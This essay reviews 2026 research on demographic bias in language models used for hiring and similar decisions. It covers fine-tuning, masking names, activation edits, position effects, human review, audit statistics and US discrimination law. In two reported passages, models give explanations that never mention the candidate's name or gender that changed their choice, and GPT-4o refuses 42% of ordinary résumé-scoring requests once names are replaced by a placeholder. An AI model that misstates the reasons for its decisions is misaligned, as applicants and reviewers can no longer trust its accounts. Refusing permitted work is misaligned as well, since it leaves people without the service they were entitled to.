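A "base" model has only learned to predict text, so comparing it with the finished assistant shows what fine-tuning (here, all the training after pretraining) changed. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten such pairs, all with downloadable weights. Each model made 70,800 choices between two résumés, covering 177 US occupations. The candidates differed in qualifications, and a header stated their gender, race and disability status.

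The researchers then estimated how much each attribute added to the log odds of being picked. The last column is calculated from their estimates:

| Attribute | Base models | Finished models | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 times |
| Black instead of white | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 times |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 times |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 times |
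| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 times |
| Technology skills for the job | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 times |

A base model would pick a woman over an otherwise equal man about 50.6% of the time, and a finished model would do so about 53.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 396% increase in the advantage for women and conclude that fine-tuning causes it.

The percentage is correct, but it makes the change look more specific to gender than it was. The base models hardly responded to anything in the résumés, including qualifications. Being a woman had about the same effect as 1.2 extra years of education before fine-tuning and 1.3 years after it, so most of the increase could come from the models learning to do the task at all. Fine-tuning may also have made the models favor women more, but the base models' preference is so small and uncertain that the true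 growth could be from under four times to over seven.

So pretraining may have planted a preference that a base model is too erratic to show. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, looked at a simpler task, which even a base model can do fairly well. They had Olmo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed Olmo 3, has published its training data and a copy of the model from each stage, so the researchers could follow the change step by step:

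| Stage | Odds that the story was about a woman, compared with the base model | Share of women if the base model's share were 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Training on sample answers | 2.31 times | 70% |
| Training on which of two answers is better | 2.77 times | 73% |
| Training on tasks that a computer can check | 3.14 times | 76% |

The largest shift toward women came when the model was trained on sample answers, before it learned from any preferences between answers. Part of that shift may come from the prompts, because the base model received the opening of a story to continue and the later versions received instructions. Writing about more women is also different from preferring them for a job.

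In both studies, stereotypes about jobs were already present after pretraining. Wang and colleagues' base models favored women more in occupations where more women work, and fine-tuning didn't measurably change that. In Olmo 3, fine-tuning raised the share of women, but the differences between occupations persisted. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also found that fine-tuning left the ranking of demographic groups largely unchanged. The link Rozado found between the models' choices and the share of women in an occupation therefore probably comes from pretraining, even if the general preference for women grows later.

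*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) found much less gender bias in fine-tuned models than in base models when they recommended jobs, which seems to contradict this. But it measured how evenly the recommended jobs were spread between groups, not whether the models preferred one candidate over another. The base models also gave only about a tenth as many recommendations as the fine-tuned models, and shorter lists differ more by chance.

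### Sample answers, raters and older models

Gadhia and colleagues searched Olmo 3's roughly 2.1 million sample answers and found only 7.7% more female words than male ones. For most of the 15 occupations, the answers that mentioned the job were mainly about men. If Olmo 3 had copied these answers, it should have written about more men in most of these jobs.

Wang and colleagues looked at a narrower set, the 110,295 examples used to train Olmo 3 on safety, such as when to refuse a harmful request. About 6,400 of them (5.8%) mention gender, which is 0.3% of the whole collection. Disability appears less often than gender or race, especially in examples that argue for a group's equal standing. The researchers see a connection between this and the finished models' penalty against disabled candidates, the group those models penalized.

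The equal-standing examples only partly match the pattern of preferences. About 10% more of them concern race than gender, yet fine-tuning increased the preference for women more than the preference for Black candidates. The examples are not hiring decisions, so if they do influence hiring choices, they must do so by generalization. Retraining Olmo 3 without them would test this directly, and the published data make that possible.

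Rozado's suggestion about the people who rate answers is hard to check because, as *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out, little is known about who most of them are. But developers train a reward model on people's ratings, then use it to score the main model's answers during training. If raters' sympathies caused the preference, reward models should generally favor women too.

Public reward models don't consistently favor women. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models and related systems and found no common direction of gender bias. Leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but preferred stereotypical statements about gender. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) also found that reward models can reward harmful stereotypes. The private reward models used to train ChatGPT or Claude could be different.

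One reward model tested in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) appears to favor men. In 73.8% of comparisons, it gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a man instead of a woman. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) warns that such a bias could spread to the language model that the reward model helps train. But a common training method compares only answers to the same prompt. If every answer to a prompt about a man gets the same bonus, those comparisons don't change, and the language model learns nothing from the bonus. This result is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about what fine-tuning does.

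Learning from older models could explain why different developers' models have similar preferences, but not how the preference began. A bias also doesn't always grow from one generation to the next. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, OpenAI's models went from favoring white names to favoring Black names, and then to no significant gap.

### Is it overcorrection?

A popular explanation is that older text favored men, developers trained their models not to do so, and the training went too far. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found 22 gender biases across six models and three tasks, all in favor of women, but suggests overcorrection only as a possible explanation. It says a clean test would compare base models with finished ones or vary the occupation.

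*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* offers some support for this idea, since it found a preference for men only in its oldest model. In that study, models that leaned more toward women also tended to lean more toward Black names, as one would expect if the same training caused both. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) consider differences between developers consistent with the idea, but say their study can't establish the cause.

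The main problem with this explanation is that the base models show no bias against women to correct. The base models in Wang and colleagues' study already favored women slightly, and the base version of Olmo 3 assumed a higher share of women than labor statistics show in nearly all of 84 occupations. Human employers also favor women slightly. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 169 field experiments in which women received 4% more positive responses than men. A model that copied employers exactly would favor women a little, much as the base models did, so "amplification" describes the change better than "overcorrection".

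Someone who thinks overcorrection explains the preference could reply that recent pretraining text already contains a lot of writing by fine-tuned chatbots. That is plausible, and testing base models from before ChatGPT would help settle the question.

Fine-tuning increased the penalty against disabled candidates, but it increased the weight on every qualification more, so the penalty shrank relative to education and experience. The increase alone seems to be further evidence against overcorrection, since training models to protect disadvantaged groups should have helped disabled candidates. Taken together, though, these figures would fit a mild push in favor of all three groups.

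### Do models value women more in general?

Rozado's results could also reflect a broader ranking of whose welfare matters more. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such rankings by asking 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes. The larger models were highly consistent. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

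The researchers gave each outcome an average value, μ, and a spread, σ, to fit the models' choices:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when the two averages are equal. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, in which the value of N lives is a × ln(N) + b, and calculated how many lives in one country were worth one life in another. GPT-4o valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly. They suspect that models' values become more alike as the models grow because their pretraining text overlaps.

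Such values seem to depend on what the model is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The overall ranking hardly changed (average correlation 0.96). But for a typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate in one context was about 2.5 times the rate in another, and the order of outcomes involving human lives was among the least stable. They calculated exchange rates differently from Mazeika and colleagues, so their results don't show how much the ten-to-one figure would change with context, but they do make it doubtful that models place a fixed value on each group's lives.

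If models had a general preference for women's welfare, they should protect women from bad outcomes about as strongly as they favor them for good ones, but in Rozado's results they don't. The medical scenarios fit this explanation even worse, because models that valued women's lives more should favor women when allocating a single donor organ, but they chose men and women about equally often. Models might value women's welfare differently depending on the task, but that explanation would fit almost any result.

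The evidence better fits a small influence on close decisions. Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, gave seven models dilemmas in which a man and a woman proposed different decisions, then swapped their genders. The swap changed the chosen decision in 8.1% of cases, and in most of those the models chose the woman's proposal both times. Qwen3-14B changed its decision in 9.4% of cases, almost always in the woman's favor, so women's proposals won 54.6% of the time overall. Changes were slightly more common when the competing values were similar, and the models' general ranking of values stayed largely the same. The models often wrote that gender had not influenced a decision that the swap had changed, so their stated reasons are a poor guide to the cause.

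Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the preference might nearly vanish for bad outcomes because eviction and arrest files, unlike promotion files, contain few achievements that a model could overrate in women. In their study, finished models gave women more credit than men for the same skills and work experience, and the advantage for women was about 30% smaller when a résumé listed no work experience. Medical files also contain few achievements, which fits the near-parity there, but the same is probably true of asylum applications, where women did better. Having the same pairs of base and finished models choose whom to lay off would show whether fine-tuning only increases the credit women get for their merits or also protects them from bad outcomes.

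## Does hiding names and gender make the choices fair?

Hiding names removes any preference the names cause, but it doesn't hide other details that reveal a person's sex or ethnicity, or remove any preference caused by the order of the files. Rozado advises organizations that use language models for high-stakes decisions to mask signs of gender and ethnicity, track how each group fares, average the model's answers over different file orders, and watch for other arbitrary influences. They should also say openly which idea of fairness they have chosen, let outsiders review the system, and let people appeal its decisions.

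He tested little of this himself. In his masking runs he kept the names and removed only the line that stated gender or ethnicity. Removing that line lowered the women's share from 56.4% to 54.1%. The evidence for his advice to hide names as well has to come from other experiments, including his own hiring study, in which men and women did equally well under neutral labels.

### Removing the name

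The fullest test of masking comes from Japan. Hoffstedde and colleagues took 60 anonymized American résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. Five models then scored each résumé from 1 to 10 for two jobs, such as doctor and nurse, under 12 men's and 12 women's first names, always with the surname Sato. The researchers ran the test three ways: with the name, with the name plus an instruction to ignore it, and with a placeholder instead of the name.

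60 résumés × 2 jobs × 24 names × 5 models × 3 versions = 43,200 requests

When names were visible, women scored 0.162 points higher than men on average, which is like giving women one extra point on about one résumé in six. All five models scored women higher, although the gap in Llama 3.3 70B was small enough to be chance. Women also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, even though they hold about 11% of managerial posts in Japan.

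The researchers told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. Women still led by 0.137 points. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the instruction reduced the lead by 0.023 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The plausible range runs from a reduction of 0.068 points to an increase of 0.021, so the instruction may have helped a little but probably removed less than half of the lead. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction.

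Removing the name cut the women's lead by 0.135 points, from 0.139 to almost nothing. (The starting figure is lower here, probably because this comparison leaves out GPT-4o, which had the strongest preference.) The design guaranteed this result, because the man's and the woman's résumés differed only in the name, and removing it made the two prompts identical. Any remaining gap had to be noise, as identical prompts got different scores 17% of the time. The filter missed no names, which is good evidence that software can find and remove Japanese names, but the experiment can't show how well masking works on real résumés, in which men and women also differ in other ways.

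GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute this to a clash with the model's safety filter. An employer who masked names this way would have had no score for about two in five applicants, and the refusals may well have depended on what was in the résumé. A different placeholder might avoid the problem.

When a model chooses between two people, their masked files still need labels, and the models in the hiring study slightly preferred the candidate labeled A. An organization should therefore assign the labels at random. In some of Rozado's scenarios, masking would also remove information needed to make the decision. An asylum claim may be about persecution of women or of an ethnic minority, and a triage nurse may need to know whether a patient could be pregnant.

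### What a masked file still reveals

Résumés without names still mention hobbies, languages and clubs. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much these details reveal. They wrote 100 résumés without names for real job ads in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each. They kept the qualifications the same and added details typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women, such as building custom PCs for one man and baking pastries for one woman.

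The models could nearly always tell who was who. This is how well one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, guessed a candidate's sex as the researchers added details (1 is perfect, and random guessing gives about 0.5):

| Details in the résumé | Score for guessing sex |
|---|---|
| Work history only | 0.47 |
| Plus languages | 0.47 |
| Plus club activities | 0.77 |
| Plus volunteering | 0.86 |
| Plus hobbies | 0.98 |

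Languages alone revealed ethnicity. Like the models, 32 volunteers identified sex and ethnicity almost perfectly once they saw all the details.

The details also changed the results. When 18 models scored the résumés one at a time, those with men's details ranked above those with women's in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight. In direct comparisons, men's details helped Chinese and Caucasian candidates but hurt Indian and Malay ones. Chinese men did best overall, and Malay and Indian candidates did worst.

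Most experiments with names have found a preference for women, the opposite of the scoring result. If both effects exist in the same system, hiding names could remove an advantage for women and leave one for men. Nobody has tested both effects on the same files. The researchers also deliberately made the stereotypes in the Singapore résumés obvious, so real résumés would probably show weaker effects.

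A robotics club may also be evidence of an applicant's skills. Tan and colleagues reply that the groups ranked similarly in jobs done mostly by men and jobs done mostly by women. They also made versions that differed only in the stated language, and the version that listed Chinese won most often in all four models they tested, although none of the jobs required Chinese. This answers the objection well for ethnicity but doesn't settle it for gender, because the language a candidate spoke gave no clue to their sex.

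Real applications also contain clues to race and sex beyond the obvious ones. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the 801 teaching applications in their audit. A simple statistical program could still predict the applicants' race and sex quite accurately, and the differences in how often each group got a high rating hardly changed. The model, GPT-3.5, may have been reacting to the remaining clues, or the groups' applications may have differed in quality, in which case there was nothing for masking to correct.

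### Instructions in realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first confirmed early results suggesting that instructions were an easy remedy for bias, then showed how fragile those results were. They took real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

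The researchers then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name and text about its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned briefly before answering, but it returned when the researchers also instructed them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black candidates and women, with smaller gaps for gender than for race. Cutting the passages about diversity from Meta's careers page text made little difference.

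Part of the change may be due to acceptance rates. With the simple prompt, the four downloadable models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants, which left few people close enough to the cutoff for a name to matter. With the realistic prompt, they accepted between 40% and 83%. A bias that was there all along would show up more clearly once more decisions were close. Whether or not this explains the change, an employer can't rely on a test that used an easier prompt than its own.

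Similarly, when Gaebler and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to follow the federal guidelines on employment discrimination, its ratings still favored women and minorities.

### Editing the model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks also tried to make information about a person's sex unavailable to the model, which an instruction to ignore it does not do. A model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Many concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers. For example, texts about women lie further along one such direction than texts about men.

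The researchers ran example texts about each group through the model and took the difference between the two averages as the direction, *u*. They then found the midpoint between the groups along it, *b*. Whenever the model read a résumé, they adjusted its activations, *v*:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u is how far the activations lie along the direction. Suppose texts about women average 3 and texts about men average 1, so the midpoint is 2. Résumés at 2.8 and 1.1 would both move to 2. Nothing else about them changes, but the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish them. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer.

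The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than one. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, which masking only names would have left in place. The models had favored applicants in alumni networks of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown or Emory. The edit shrank this gap even though the researchers had found the direction with a different set of texts.

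The edit had little effect on general ability in most models. On a standard test of knowledge, three of the four lost about one point or less, and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. Some decisions changed much more. With the realistic prompt, the share of applicants Gemma-3 12B accepted rose from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't easily explain a rise of 13.5 points. The gaps between groups were at most about 12 points, so even raising every group to the level of the most favored one should have added less than that. The edit probably also made the model less strict.

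Only someone who has a model's weights can make this kind of edit. An employer could edit Llama or DeepSeek this way, but only the developers could edit GPT or Claude. The experiments had models judge one person at a time, so they did not test whether the edit would remove the preference in Rozado's paired choices.

### Averaging over both orders

Rozado's remedy for the position effect is to repeat each decision several times with the files in random order and average the results. It works because whatever a file gains from being first in one run, it loses by being second in another. The table applies the equation for position and quality from the work on models as judges to a file that would win 60% of the time if order had no effect:

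| How often first place wins a tie | The file wins when first | The file wins when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no position effect) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 57% (Rozado's average) | 67% | 53% | 60% |
| 95% | 97% | 7% | 52% |

Averaging recovers the model's original preference almost exactly when the position effect is mild, but leaves the preferred file only slightly ahead when the effect is very strong. If the model answered once in each order, its two answers in the last row would conflict about nine times in ten.

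*Utility Engineering* treats such a disagreement as indifference. That rule is sensible for studying a model's preferences, but an organization still has to choose whom to promote. More runs might reveal a slight preference for one candidate, but a preference this weak probably shouldn't decide the promotion, particularly if the names are still visible and might be its cause. Drawing lots would be fairer, and asking a person to look for further evidence would be better still. The organization shouldn't let the model break the tie with one more answer, because the order of the candidates would then decide the result.

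Agreement between the two orders can also be misleading, because it can happen by luck. If two files are exactly equal and the model picks the first one 57% of the time, asking it once in each order will still produce the same person about half the time.

Random order is also less efficient than using each order equally often, as Tan and colleagues did in their comparisons. With two candidates, two runs in random order will use the same order half the time, and then the effect of order doesn't cancel. With four candidates there are 24 possible orders. Roy and colleagues ran all of them and found that the strongest candidate was most likely to win when listed last. An employer could use just four orders that put each candidate in each place once. The labels need shuffling too. The system in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* reassigns them at random,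 so that any preference for a particular label roughly averages out.

With some models, relying on a single order of the candidates is worse than guessing. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra, two of the four models Roy and colleagues tested, picked the better-qualified candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first, although they could also declare a tie.

Averaging does nothing about gender. Rozado's 56.4% is already an average over both orders, because each sex came first equally often.

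### Rating people one at a time

When a model sees only one file at a time, the order of candidates can't affect its judgment. Rozado notes that models also seem to treat the sexes more equally this way, as they did in his hiring study. Assessing people one at a time also suits mortgages and asylum claims better than comparing two people.

A test that only counts yes-or-no answers could miss a bias, because those answers can stay the same when a model's scores would change. Roy and colleagues added qualifications to résumés or removed them, and compared yes-or-no decisions, grades from 1 to 5 and scores from 0 to 100. The scores responded best to the changes. One model, MiniMax-M3, gave a software engineer's résumé an average of 72 points, which fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones. When it had to answer yes or no, it shortlisted all three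 versions every time.

The same score also means different things depending on the model. The score that best separated a model's own yes answers from its no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An employer who switched models and kept the old cutoff could end up with a very different shortlist.

Single ratings aren't always fairer, either. Tan and colleagues shortlisted every résumé that reached the top score for its job. All 41 versions had the same qualifications, so they should have tied. Instead, the average group had a résumé shortlisted for only about 30% of the jobs. Because only the top score counted, even a small difference could keep a résumé off the shortlist. The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups was 6.3 points, almost the same as the 6.5 points in direct comparisons, though the two figures measure different things.

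This limits how useful single ratings are for deciding who gets a promotion or a donor organ. The employer still has to turn the scores into a choice, and a bias of a fraction of a point can decide between two close candidates. Treating small differences as ties would help, and so does letting the model declare a tie in direct comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models declared a tie every time two applications had identical content, whether the names suggested different races or the applicants had different hobbies.

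### Human review

Most developers require a person to review such decisions, and Rozado recommends outside oversight and a way to appeal. Review will help only if the reviewer can notice a bias and is willing to overrule the model.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the United States. For each job, participants read five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. All the main candidates had men's names. Participants first chose without help and then saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, which the researchers had biased to different degrees. These are the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager:

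| Recommendations | AI favored white candidates | People picked more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias toward the others | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias toward the others | 0% | 9% |

Without AI recommendations, people chose evenly between the groups. When the AI was moderately biased, they copied its bias almost exactly, whichever group it favored. They showed some resistance only when the bias was extreme. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them.

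The experiment made it easy to go along with the AI. The four suitable candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following its advice, and they were online volunteers with no stake in the outcome. The analysis also left out every trial in which someone picked the unsuitable candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Professional recruiters with more time might do better. But a name is most likely to affect a model's choice when good candidates are closely matched, and a preference of 56% is much harder to spot than the biases in this study.

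The model's explanations do little to show whether a name affected its decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and its explanations never mentioned either. For example, it accepted Tamika Williams with the explanation that about 20 years of experience and an engineering degree outweighed a poorly formatted résumé. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, and gave the formatting as one reason. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable, so an applicant who appeals will rarely be able to show that a name made the difference.

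Training may help somewhat. Participants who took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing were up to 13 points more likely to pick candidates who went against the stereotype, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Having reviewers make their own choice before they see the model's might also help, because participants chose evenly when they had no advice, but Wilson and colleagues didn't test this.

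### What an audit can detect

Rozado advises organizations to monitor outcomes by group even if they mask names. To do that, they need many decisions to compare and a record of each person's sex and ethnicity, kept where the model can't see it.

Suppose that a company uses a model to choose between a man and a woman for each promotion, and that the model picks the woman 56% of the time and the man 44%. An audit checks whether the women's share differs from 50%. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs this many decisions:

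n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.56 × 0.44)) ÷ 0.06)² ≈ 540

The 0.06 is the distance between 56% and 50%. The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the chance of success. A company that makes 20 such promotions a year would need 27 years. With 100 decisions, it would find the bias only about one time in five. Smaller preferences take far longer to find:

| True share of women picked | Decisions needed |
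|---|---|
| 56% | about 540 |
| 54% | about 1,200 |
| 51.3% in men's favor (the split for bad outcomes) | about 11,600 |

Only a very large employer, or a vendor that pools its customers' records, could detect gaps like these from outcomes alone. Gaebler and colleagues had data on 801 teachers, which was too few for precise estimates. Women did better than men if only the top rating counted as a success, and about equally well at lower cutoffs. *Knowledge at Wharton*, the business school's online magazine, reports that this measure was still too imprecise for strong conclusions when the project grew to 11 models.

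Even a clear gap wouldn't establish its cause, because the women who applied may have been better qualified. The audit could also miss bias if the men had slightly stronger files and the model favored women, because the two effects could cancel out.

Swapping the labels on the same files avoids both errors, and the company doesn't have to wait for new decisions. About 60 pairs are enough to detect a preference as strong as Rozado's 56.4% if the model's choices depend mostly on the files and the labels change them only in the woman's favor. If the choices depend only on the labels, the company needs about 480 pairs. With 48,048 pairs for each model, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* could detect a gap in callback rates as small as 0.18 points. The company should run the test with its own prompt and kind of files, and repeat it whenever either changes, because adding a paragraph about company culture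 can bring a bias back.

A system that masks names will automatically pass a name-swap test, as happened with the Japanese résumés, even if it marks people down for their hobbies or college. To find that kind of bias, an auditor has to swap the hobbies and colleges too.

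## What counts as a fair choice, and what does the law require?

If an audit finds that a model picks 56 women for every 44 men, that ratio alone doesn't make the choices unfair or illegal. Whether they are unfair depends on the definition of fairness, and whether they are illegal depends on which jurisdiction's law applies. In the United States, the legal outcome also increasingly depends on whether a federal agency or a rejected applicant brings the case.

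### Two ideas of fairness

The best argument for individual fairness, or treating similar people similarly, is that people apply for jobs and loans one at a time. A man who loses a promotion because of his sex is no better off if men did well in another department. The principle also protects whoever is disfavored, so nobody has to decide first which groups deserve help and how much.

The rule that similar people should be treated similarly can fail because the files used to compare them may already be unfair. If a manager rates women lower than men for the same work, a model that treats equal ratings equally will pass on the manager's bias.

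The best case for group fairness starts with the fact that a single rejected applicant can't tell whether the ratings were skewed, while a company with thousands of decisions can see that one group keeps losing. *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case, shows how a rule that is the same for everyone can still put one group at a disadvantage. A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, and the company couldn't show that the work required a diploma.

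Rozado puts several goals under the heading of group fairness. Demographic parity means picking the same share of each group. Other versions require equal error rates, so that a model wrongly turns down qualified people equally often in every group. Corrective justice favors a group to make up for disadvantages elsewhere.

### The conflict in numbers

These goals can conflict when one group has a larger share of qualified people, known as its base rate. Suppose that 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and that half of group A but only a fifth of group B are qualified:

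| | Group A | Group B | Group A, with fewer people picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| Qualified people picked | 400 | 160 | 100 |
| Unqualified people picked | 100 | 40 | 25 |
| Precision (share of those picked who are qualified) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of qualified people found | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| False positive rate (share of unqualified people picked) | 20% | 5% | 5% |

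In the first two columns, the model finds qualified people equally well in both groups, and picking someone is equally good evidence that the person is qualified. Yet an unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to get through. This follows from the definitions:

False positive rate = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − p) ÷ p × s

Here b is the base rate, p is the precision and s is the share of qualified people found. If p and s are the same for both groups but b differs, the false positive rates must differ too. The only exception is a model that never picks an unqualified person, since both rates are then zero.

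An imperfect system can equalize false positive rates and precision even when base rates differ, as the last column shows. Rozado overstates the result when he writes that it can't. If the system finds 20% of the qualified people in group A and 80% in group B, both groups have 80% precision and a 5% false positive rate. Hardly anyone would call this fair, because the system misses 400 qualified people in group A instead of 100. Equalizing the measures becomes impossible only when a third, the share of qualified people found, must be equal too. The work he cites by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan also has three conditions.

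He offers the theorem as an example of tension between individual and group fairness, but all three measures compare groups, so the conflict is within group fairness. A simpler case shows the tension he has in mind. Suppose there are 700 places for these 2,000 applicants, and the employer knows exactly who is qualified. Choosing by qualification would give 500 places to group A and 200 to group B. Demographic parity would give each group 350, so even with perfect predictions, 150 qualified people from group A would lose their places to 150 unqualified people from group B.

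### Which idea do the models follow?

Rozado's experiments can't show which view of fairness prevails in AI systems, because swapping the labels gives men and women the same base rate, and both views then predict that each will be chosen 50% of the time.

The results violate individual fairness, because labels changed some of the choices, and demographic parity, because women won 56.4% of the contests. Corrective justice could explain extra help for women seeking venture capital or board seats, but it less easily explains extra help in custody cases, where stereotypes already favor mothers.

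The models also had no running total to balance, since every decision began a new conversation. To separate the views, a researcher would need unequal files and several places to fill at once. For example, a model could choose ten people from a list of ten men and ten women, in which seven of the ten strongest files belong to men. In a second version, the men's and women's names would change places:

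| What the model does | Women picked when men have seven of the ten best files | Women picked when women have seven |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only the files | 3 | 7 |
| Aims for equal numbers | 5 | 5 |
| Favors women | More than 3 | More than 7 |

On the first list, a model that balances the sexes could look the same as one that favors women, but the two would differ on the second. Even then, the results would show how the model behaves but not whether its developers intended it.

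Rozado suggests that for most uses, an AI system can follow local law without anyone having to settle the philosophical dispute over fairness. But American law contains a version of the same dispute.

### Treatment and impact

The main federal law on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It bars employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and it covers promotions, layoffs and relocations. Separate laws cover mortgages and rentals.

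Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages one protected group more than another. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule would probably exclude more women than men, so it is legal only if the business needs it.

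If an employer uses a model that favors women for promotions 56.4% of the time, a man who is passed over can claim disparate treatment, because his file would have had a better chance under a woman's name. He can sue on the same terms as a woman, since the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of majority groups don't need extra evidence to bring such a claim.

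Winning would be harder, because he would normally have to prove that the employer intended to treat men and women differently, and a manager who consults a chatbot may not know that names affect its choices. Courts have not settled how the intent requirement applies to a preference inside a model. An employer who kept using the model after an audit revealed the preference would have a much weaker defense.

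He would also have trouble showing that the preference affected him. In 1,000 contests between a man and a woman, 564 men would lose, compared with 500 if the model had no preference. If the labels only helped women, about 64 of those 564 men, or 11%, would have lost because of the labels. The average therefore can't show that any particular man probably lost because of his sex. Title VII requires somewhat less, only that sex was a "motivating factor", although an employer who proves that it would have made the same choice anyway doesn't have to pay damages. The most useful evidence would come from running the man's own case many times with the names exchanged, if he could obtain the files and the prompt.

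A disparate-impact claim doesn't require proof of intent. The usual first check is the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group:

Impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. Applied to Rozado's three gender experiments, the rule gives these ratios for men:

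| Experiment | Men's rate ÷ women's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes, name and gender stated | 43.6% ÷ 56.4% | 0.77 |
| Good outcomes, name only | 45.9% ÷ 54.1% | 0.85 |
| Bad outcomes (share who avoided being picked) | 48.7% ÷ 51.3% | 0.95 |

The effect that the Manhattan Institute called modest is large enough to fail the usual legal check, and deleting the line that states gender would shrink it enough to pass. But a small employer would have too few contests for the difference to be statistically significant, and the ratio would change in a real applicant pool, where people rarely compete in pairs of one man and one woman.

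If the case went further, the employer would have to explain why the job requires a preference for women's names, which would be difficult. The plaintiff could also point to masking as a fairer alternative. A practice that responds to gender isn't strictly neutral, but the plaintiff could argue that using the model for everyone is the neutral practice. Disparate impact, the doctrine that VerBruggen opposes, may therefore be the more practical claim for men.

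### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of the hiring vendor Pymetrics, shows how much the result of the four-fifths rule depends on what an auditor compares. The Pymetrics tools were not language models. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. For each job, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database, then recommended applicants whose play resembled that of the employees.

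With the applications to all employers pooled, every group passes:

| Group | Recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 |
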